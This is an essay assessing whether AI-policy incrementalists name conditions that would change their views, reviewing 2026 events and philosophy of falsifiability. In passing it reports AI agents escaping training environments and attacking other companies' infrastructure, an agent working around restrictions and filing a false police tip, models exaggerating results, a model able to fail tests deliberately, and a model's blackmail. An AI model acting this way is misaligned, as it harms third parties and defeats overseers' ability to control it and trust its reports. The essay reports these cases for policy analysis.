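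A small accident helps only if people learn about it and fix the cause, and in 2026 the record was mixed. OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of shared software, before they attacked Hugging Face. The public learned of this only in September, so other companies had no warning from the earlier accident. In late August OpenAI announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, notes that no law required it to publish so much detail. OpenAI had to pause training and testing again in September, after another agent escaped from a training environment. The correction failed if the same weakness caused both escapes, but if the second had a new cause, OpenAI fixed one problem and then found another, which is how incrementalists expect learning to work.

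In October Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip" (October 2026) and a report in The Business Times, the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

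Anthropic considered the impact minimal, which fits the claim that AI agents will cause small harms before large ones. The delay counts against the claim that people will notice quickly. A false tip that fooled the police could have led them to investigate an innocent person long before anyone at Anthropic knew.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That should prevent a repeat during testing, but it doesn't correct the tendency to work around restrictions. Companies also can't cut off internet access for agents that customers use to work on the web.

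Buterin would support a large cut in computing power if liability proved too weak. Kapoor and Narayanan still want policymakers to clarify when companies are liable for their agents, so liability has barely been tested. It is too early to say that it has failed, and Buterin didn't say how long to wait.

### Automation inside AI companies

Narayanan said in 2025 that he would change many of his views if AI companies' employees were widely deferring to AI. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

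AI is also getting better at deciding what to do next in research. In "TasteVal" (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 experts eight open-ended research tasks, and the same coding agent ran the experiments they designed. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task.

AI has done much worse at coming up with important new methods. For "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

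These figures measure how much work AI does and how well. Narayanan's condition was about authority, such as whether anyone overrules the AI and who approves spending. A company could let AI write all its code while managers still made every important decision, or hand those decisions to AI while people still wrote some of the code. The METR staff working inside Anthropic are in a good position to find out who makes the decisions there. The public evidence so far suggests that events have met the condition but doesn't show it.

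His other condition, AI research that runs in a closed loop without people, has not been met. It is stricter than Anthropic's test of "dramatically accelerated" progress, because progress could double or triple while people stayed in charge. In his July keynote, Narayanan encouraged researchers to set clear boundaries on what they hand over to AI. He warned that if they accepted the loss of much of their work, the political backlash against AI would grow even stronger.

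Some people who expect slow progress now think the remaining uncertainty is enough reason to plan. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the *AI 2027* team. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference isn't huge and that society needs a plan that makes sense either way. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary. Erdil considered a 20% chance enough reason to plan, without waiting for any event he had named in advance.

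### New science

In the joint statement that Asterisk published in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029, but that expectation proved wrong in mathematics within a year.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz wrote in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Later that month Anthropic posted "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", which refuted a long-standing assumption about how much time some logic problems require. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human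 input.

These cases were part of a wider pattern. The LessWrong post "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in 1992 through 2025 combined.

The discoveries count as made "independently" even though people built the models and chose most of the problems, since scientists also work on questions that other people pose and still get credit for what they find. A defender of the forecast could argue more plausibly that it was meant only for sciences that need laboratories, unlike mathematics, but it wasn't worded that way. As written, the forecast has failed for mathematics and remains open for research that depends on physical experiments.

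The forecast's failure doesn't trigger any policy, because nobody had attached one to the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor can also explain the failure in a way that is consistent with much of their earlier work. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and that its performance on open-ended tasks is falling further behind. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest research results to check, particularly when a computer can do it. The explanation also fits the weak results in inventing training methods.

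The distinction would be more convincing if they had made it before the results came in. The joint statement's signatories had expected fast progress on benchmarks, which mostly have checkable answers, but they didn't expect this to produce new knowledge so soon.

People on the two sides responded differently to the results. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030 when he signed the statement, and in Patel's discussion he expected superintelligence in 2027. Kapoor and his colleagues founded an organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. Strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do, has not arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that its arrival would mean their view had failed.

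### Assistants, forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan's condition about a general assistant that he would want to use expires at the end of December 2026. AI agents have become much better at long tasks. In May, Google announced that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines, Google hadn't released the code, and nobody had checked whether the agents had copied existing systems. They still accepted the claim as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with almost no help.

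An assistant also has to deal with unfamiliar websites, resist malicious instructions and stop when it reaches a limit. Anthropic's October report is discouraging on the last point, since someone who gives an agent a credit card wants it to stop when a payment fails, not look for another way to pay. Narayanan was still presenting the normal technology view in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Events do not seem to have met his condition, but only he can say for certain, because it depends on what he would want to use.

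The predictions that AI wouldn't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, can't be settled as written. AI's success in mathematics is little evidence about either. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is right. A fair test would have to compare an AI system with a trained team on the same questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor would first have to say how large a lead counts as meaningful and whether the team may use AI.

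Their main economic prediction, slow adoption, has held up fairly well. Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Gallup found that 16% of employees used it at work every day in the third quarter. Neither figure measures how quickly it is adopted by criminals or AI companies' own researchers, the groups that cause most concern about safety.

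### The other defenders' tests

Thierer accepts precaution when a harm is probable, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The attack on Hugging Face was immediate, and after several such incidents another is probable. But the company recovered and the attack was not catastrophic, so events have not met his test. In September he opposed the Sanders bill as strongly as ever.

Cowen expected that if well-informed people believed a disaster was coming, market prices would reflect it. Instead, the stock market boomed alongside the construction of data centers, as the economist Jason Furman described in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026). By Cowen's standard the boom is reassuring, but investors would also buy shares if they expected large profits first and trouble later.

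Hanson's liability rule would have applied to the events of July, because agents that escape from a test and attack another company to learn how they are graded show some of his warning signs. A court following his rule could have ordered OpenAI to pay extra damages, which would have set a useful precedent but would not have been a drastic measure.

Ball thought models that change their own parameters as they work would need quite different governance. The incidents of 2026 didn't test this, because they involved models that had escaped or ignored restrictions, regardless of how those models learned. His worries about AI agents grew anyway, and he joined the call to prepare for a slowdown.

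The table is current as of 5 December 2026. Several responses predate the most relevant evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their long essay in September, before Anthropic disclosed the website incidents and before the UK institute's test and most of the mathematical results, so they may still change their position.

| Condition or prediction | What happened | Verdict | The author's response |
|---|---|---|---|
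| OpenAI: a model reaches Critical capability | Astra reached it in cybersecurity | Met | OpenAI added safeguards and released the model |
| Joint statement: AI can't independently discover new science by early 2029 | AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, or made progress on them | Failed in mathematics, open elsewhere | AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check |
| Narayanan: cyber capabilities favour attackers | Two models compromised an unguarded network every time | Too vague to settle | A shift is plausible and defenders need urgent help (before the test) |
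| Narayanan: a trial shows AI guiding novices to make smallpox | No matching trial | Not met | Governments should control materials and equipment |
| Narayanan: AI companies defer to AI internally | AI writes most code, but who holds authority is unclear | Not shown | Automating tasks is different from automating a whole process |
| Narayanan: AI research becomes a closed loop | People still take part | Not met | Governments might regulate it |
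| Narayanan: a general assistant works by the end of 2026 | Agents manage long software tasks but ignore some restrictions | Apparently not met | None specific to the deadline |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI doesn't meaningfully beat people at forecasting or persuasion | The threshold has no figure | Too vague to settle | Human performance can also improve |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: strong AGI arrives within a decade | It has not arrived | Not met | They still defend their framework |
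| Thierer: a harm passes all four parts of his test | Escapes did limited, repairable damage | Not met | He opposes a ban and a shared slowdown |
| Cowen: markets price in a disaster | Share prices boomed | Not met | None specific to 2026 |
| Buterin: liability is too weak | Policymakers have yet to clarify liability for agents | Too vague to settle | None specific to 2026 |
| Ball: models change their own parameters as they work | The year's incidents didn't test this | Not tested | He backed preparations for a slowdown for other reasons |

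## Whether a missing condition makes the position unfalsifiable

Incrementalists make at least four claims, and evidence bears on each of them differently. Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions were too vague for the events of 2026 to settle, and neither Ball nor Thierer has said what would make him support a ban. A critic who concluded from this that incrementalism is unfalsifiable, meaning compatible with every possible observation, would be treating it as a single claim.

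### Popper, Duhem and Lakatos

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He later contrasted Einstein's theory of gravity with Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends passing starlight by a definite amount, and astronomers who photographed stars during the eclipse of 1919 could have found that it didn't. Adler attributed behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. A follower of Adler could say that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. People's behaviour was no evidence for the theory, because the theory fitted whatever they did.

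Popper didn't think that unfalsifiable statements were meaningless or false. Some could even be proved true. The blogger humeanbeing, in *Falsificationism is false*, gives the textbook example of the claim that life exists elsewhere in an infinite universe. Finding life on one other planet would prove this, but no number of empty planets would refute it. A warning that AI will some day cause a catastrophe has the same form unless it includes a date.

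Popper, who was also a gradualist in politics, preferred small reforms to grand plans because reformers could compare the results they expected with the results they got. By that reasoning, reformers who never say what results they expect give up the main advantage of small steps.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists can't test a hypothesis alone, because they need other assumptions, for example about their instruments, to get a prediction from it. If the prediction fails, they know that something is wrong but not what. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory implied. Astronomers kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, but nobody found it. Einstein showed in 1915 that the fault this time was in Newton's theory.

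Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who worked with Popper in London, argued in 1970 that scientists often protect a theory by changing the assumptions around it, and may be right to. He judged such changes by whether they led to new predictions that came true. For example, by assuming that there was another planet beyond Uranus, astronomers could work out where to point a telescope. Lakatos called a research programme "degenerating" when scientists only explained away its failures afterwards, though he thought no single failure could prove that this was happening.

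### Four claims

In the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called "AI is normal technology" a description, a prediction and a prescription. Their case against drastic measures is easier to test when its claims are grouped by the kind of evidence that could count against them.

| Claim | Content | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | AI's effects on society will be slow | Large, rapid effects before a stated date |
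| Causal thesis | The main limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system | A better model that has large effects while everything around it stays the same |
| Policy rule | Governments should not restrict AI development now | Nothing directly, because it is advice |
| Value claim | A state should not restrict freedom on grounds that reasonable people dispute | Moral argument, though evidence can show whether the grounds are still in dispute |

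People can accept some of these claims and reject others. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right even though AI isn't normal. It also notes that they set out to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition, but defended several. Those propositions make their position easier to test, because people can check them one at a time.

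#### The forecast

The forecast of slow adoption is the easiest to refute. If American adults were using generative AI for more than half of their working hours before 2030, nobody could reasonably call adoption slow. One forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor signed, about AI discovering new science, has already proved wrong in mathematics.

Duhem's difficulty appears when people disagree about what to count. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures could be right, because the questions were different. The two groups also disagree about whose adoption matters. AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive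 users will set the pace, especially AI companies, governments and armies. Narayanan and Kapoor look at how ordinary workers change their habits. They observe that each side seems to become more certain it was right as more evidence on adoption comes out.

They could also explain away a failed forecast in a way that is harder to rule out. They say that people's choices could produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, so their view is as much a prescription as a prediction. In his July keynote, Narayanan said that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems behaved well, and that avoiding it would take a lot of hard work. If AI did take over companies quickly, he could say that people had ignored his advice, not that his forecast had failed. Forecasters can prevent this by basing their forecasts on the policies they expect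 governments to adopt.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain the mathematical results by saying that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. This explanation does fairly well on Lakatos's test. Narayanan had mentioned the pattern to Cotra in April 2025 and repeated it in the keynote, three months before OpenAI posted its manuscripts, so he didn't invent it afterwards. But he hadn't used it to predict the results. In the keynote he said language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, though he allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas. The explanation also implies that AI will keep lagging on open-ended work, which could prove false. If expert reviewers start accepting research papers by AI agents, Narayanan and Kapoor will need another explanation.

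#### The causal thesis

The causal thesis is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many steps separate a more capable model from its effects on society, and that most of the limits on AI arise in those steps. A cancer drug that an AI system designed in an afternoon would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. A new model should therefore not change anyone's opinion of the thesis. They apply this consistently. When GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and interest in their essay rose, they told new supporters that they might have misunderstood it.

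In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and they call it a very weak claim. They add that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them, so they don't mean this as a boast. But a tautology, such as "either it will rain tomorrow or it won't", is true whatever happens, so it can't help a government choose between policies. It is nearly impossible to deny that many steps lie between a model and its effects, but those steps could take anywhere from a weekend to decades.

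Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion that people needn't worry so much about how fast capabilities improve requires a much stronger claim, that the steps would take long enough for people to respond in every case that could end in catastrophe. This claim is far from tautological, and they themselves say that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption. *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about the word "normal", asking how it can apply to systems that match people's abilities fairly closely and transform the economy.

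Some versions of the causal thesis have testable implications. In the keynote, Narayanan divided software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that the engineers understand and can answer for. He estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work, and said that AI wasn't reducing the rest. If so, a team whose coding took no time would still need two thirds as long for each project, and could finish at most 1.5 times as many. A company whose engineers regularly finished five times as many comparable projects would show that AI was reducing the other work too.

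Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face counted against their claim that risks arise mainly from deployment. Because they accept that an event counted against their theory, it isn't unfalsifiable in Popper's sense.

They expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong wholesale. This should make the thesis easier to test, because many of its implications would fail at about the same time. A single failure, such as the one in mathematics, might be due to a mistaken side assumption. That explanation would be much less plausible if agents became reliable, offices reorganised around them and engineers' output multiplied, all within a year or two.

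#### The policy rule

"Do not restrict AI development now" is advice, like "never lend money to relatives". It can be bad advice, but no observation could prove it false. A fairer complaint is that if its author never says when it would stop applying, nobody can tell whether the author is applying it consistently or just finding new reasons for it.

Incrementalists can defend gradual adaptation on several grounds: AI's effects will be slow, defenders will keep up with attackers, restrictions will gain only a few months, officials will write bad rules, and the state has no right to interfere. Each of these is open to challenge by evidence or argument, but an incrementalist can keep the same position until all of them fail. If evidence refuted the first two, for example, someone who had started by arguing that AI was no great danger could now argue that it was very dangerous but that restrictions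 wouldn't work, and give the same advice.

Authors can avoid this by saying which reasons the rule depends on. Narayanan partly did so in his answer about the smallpox trial, where he made his support for a pause depend on whether the pause would work against attackers.

#### The value claim

Evidence alone can't settle whether a state may restrict freedom on grounds that reasonable people reject. It might put the danger beyond reasonable doubt, but somebody has to decide whose doubts are reasonable. If Narayanan and Kapoor count their own doubts as reasonable, they could block any restriction by continuing to doubt. They could solve this by accepting an outside judgment, such as a two-thirds vote of a scientific panel that neither side chose.

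Narayanan doesn't seem to treat the principle as absolute. In his conversation with Cotra, he said measures that reduce freedom need far more justification than measures such as funding research. But he strongly supported making AI companies more transparent, even though this would reduce their freedom somewhat. He weighs freedom against danger, so evidence about the danger can still change his conclusion.

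### How much one observation should change a view

Few observations refute a whole view outright, so it is more useful to ask how much an observation should shift people's confidence. That depends on how much likelier the observation is under one view than under the other:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation under the rival view ÷ chance under the normal technology view)

Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to the normal technology view and 10% to the rival view, that AI will soon improve itself far beyond human abilities. The odds of the rival view are then 1 to 9. An observation three times likelier under the rival view changes the odds to 3 to 9, which raises its probability to 25%. An observation equally likely under both views leaves it at 10%.

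Not seeing something can also be evidence. Suppose the observation had a 60% chance under the rival view and a 20% chance under the normal technology view. The chances of not seeing it are then 40% and 80%, so its absence halves the odds of the rival view to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%. Anyone who says that no observation could make them more worried about AI must therefore accept that none could reassure them either.

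Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views, which implies that it is equally likely under their view and the rival one. Their reason is that their thesis allows for rapid progress in capabilities, but a view can allow for an event and still make it less likely than a rival view does. Suppose that people with the rival view gave a series of breakthroughs within one year a 90% chance, and that people with the normal technology view, who are open to fast or slow progress, gave it 30%. The breakthroughs would then be three times as likely under the rival view, even though both views allow for them.

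Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they expected the breakthroughs too. They have a good case on benchmarks, because they and members of the *AI 2027* team agreed in advance that AI might soon match experts on all the main ones. Both groups also signed the forecast that failed in mathematics. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence about which of them is right than it might seem, although people who expected fast progress were presumably less surprised by it.

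The 10% is only an example, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on such a number. But the method doesn't require exact figures. Both sides could say in advance which view makes an observation more likely, and whether the difference is small or large.

Narayanan similarly proposed judging worldviews by many indicators. He accepted that his claim about the outside world limiting AI's speed was too imprecise for a forecasting site, but he thought people could still test it. Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent observations, each 1.3 times as likely under the rival view, would multiply that view's odds by about 14 and raise its probability from 10% to about 60%.

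The proposal depends on honest judges and independent indicators. Three tests of the same model's coding ability are closer to one observation than to three. Judges with a worldview may also read the evidence to suit it, as both sides seem to have done with adoption. It would help if the two sides agreed on the indicators beforehand and let other people collect the results. Even then, someone who had reached 60% would have to say what governments should do.

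### Reasons for not naming a threshold

One reason not to name a threshold is that people might game it. According to Goodhart's law in economics, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A developer that needed a licence above a certain test score could train its model to score just below that level, and a campaigner who wanted a ban could design a test that every model would fail. Kaplan made a similar objection to limits on perplexity.

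The risk that companies will train their models to avoid meeting a stated condition is serious for laws but much smaller for opinions. A company is unlikely to redesign its training because a professor has said what would change his mind. A law can reduce the risk by naming the ability and the level while independent evaluators keep the test questions secret. The evaluators would also have to check whether a model was failing on purpose, since Astra could fail deliberately when testers told it to.

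Incrementalists also worry about committing to a number that soon becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After three years, developers could reach the same level with 1/27 of the computation, so a limit based on today's requirements would be 27 times too high. The fall isn't steady. By one estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2 on its own. But authors can revise a threshold every year, provided they give their reasons and do it before an event rather than in response to one.

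The best reason for not stating a condition is that benchmarks don't yet measure the right things. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people might not know that human-level AI had arrived even after the fact. In his keynote, Narayanan explained that an AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, or might fail unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task. A business could use the first agent for the tasks it can do, but would get little use from the second. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two. The team measured reliability separately and found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply.

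But Narayanan and Kapoor could also base a condition on that research. If unreliability is one of the main things holding agents back, a 30-point rise in reliability in a year would suggest that the barrier was disappearing. They could say now what they would conclude from such a rise.

Tegmark suggested avoiding the problem by setting limits on harm instead of capability. In the debate Shapira hosted, Tegmark gave the example of nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators check a plane's parts against technical standards rather than asking anyone to prove that it won't crash, and he asked what the equivalent would be for a system as general as AI. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from how often its components fail, but nobody has comparable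 figures for superintelligence, so a limit on harm would also need better measurements.

Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason in the guide. They accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revision, but think that point is too far off for anyone to prepare for, just as people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not have prepared for electricity. It is reasonable to ask how they would recognise that this distant world was arriving sooner than they expected, though it would be unfair to ask them to describe it.

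These objections are better reasons for setting rough, temporary thresholds than for setting none. An author who can't give a number can still name someone to judge whether drastic measures are warranted, or give a range and promise to narrow it later.

### The same test for people who want a ban

Incrementalists have also accused their opponents of being unfalsifiable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Barnett and his co-authors aren't neutral, since they wrote the essay for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

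Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems alien preferences, and that sufficiently powerful systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no testable predictions about weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's friendliness is very little evidence of its preferences, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. Many motives are compatible with bringing cookies, they argue, but nobody should assume the worst without specific evidence.

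The book's central claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because it would be false if someone built superintelligence with current methods and people survived. But nobody can use this test to decide whether to build superintelligence.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that existing evidence counts against the theory, which it couldn't do if the theory were strictly unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of alien drives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and antisemitism from the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human. This is an ordinary disagreement about which theory makes the evidence likelier.

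Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss friendly chatbots as evidence in much the same way as Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss breakthroughs. Both pairs may be right about these particular observations, but they would become unaccountable if they treated every inconvenient observation this way. Barnett and colleagues don't name a condition either. They expect a long middle period in which AI systems can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world, and they compare such systems to Microsoft. They don't say what would show that this period will be too short for people to learn from their mistakes.

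#### Conditions for ending a ban

In the October 2025 statement that Ball and Tegmark debated, the ban on superintelligence lasts at least until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. These are conditions for ending a restriction instead of starting one, but the same five questions apply. The statement scores 2 out of 5:

- **Observation.** Pollsters can survey scientists and the public, so this earns a point. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.
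- **Threshold.** "Broad" and "strong" have no figures.
- **Judge.** The statement names nobody.
- **Measure.** A prohibition earns a point, again generously, because signatories disagree about what it would stop. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described the statement as a call for superintelligence research to stop. Mowshowitz (2025), in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, said that he had signed it too, but that it wasn't a call to pause at present.
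- **Preconditions.** The statement lists what must happen before the ban ends, but doesn't promise to end it then.

Narayanan's answer about the smallpox trial got the same score. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. If the signatories believed that superintelligence could never meet them, their conditions would make no difference and the ban would be permanent. Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone can prove that superintelligence is safe, but he only asks that the risk be very low.

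Ball objected to the conditions more than to the ban. He said he would have stayed silent about a simple statement that people should never build superintelligence, but he couldn't see how research could continue under a ban that lasted until somebody had shown superintelligence was safe. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball. Naming a condition gives opponents something definite to criticise, which may be one reason incrementalists seldom do it.

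Scher and colleagues are much more exact about when their treaty would restrict AI than about when it would lift those restrictions. They say the conditions for lifting them may include years of success in AI safety research, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments could add further requirements, such as dealing with unemployment or the concentration of power. If the list kept growing, the treaty could outlast the danger it was meant to prevent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists possible conditions for relaxing such limits and grades them against a set of criteria. Nobody seems to have done the same for the conditions under which incrementalists would accept a limit.

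#### Where restrictions would stop

Kapoor and Narayanan asked people who want extraordinary measures to say how far they would go. Scher and colleagues partly answer them in a draft treaty that would ban research that brings superintelligence closer, with inspectors checking compliance partly by interviewing researchers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They accept a ban on some research partly because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving threefold every year, and they don't think governments should monitor those computers.

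In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also worried that governments would gain permanent power over what people may build, publish and research if each new digital technology with both good and harmful uses led to restrictions like those on AI. No treaty on AI could fully answer this worry, because AI won't be the last such technology. By contrast, governments built the controls on nuclear weapons once and didn't have to rebuild them every few years. An expiry date would make permanent power less likely, because a government would have to defend the restrictions again to keep them.

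Scher and colleagues oppose delaying a pause because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor start from much the same uncertainty but think governments shouldn't restrict freedom because of risks nobody can estimate. Vague conditions therefore favour whichever policy is already in force. That policy is currently to let development continue, so incrementalists gain more from vagueness than their opponents do.
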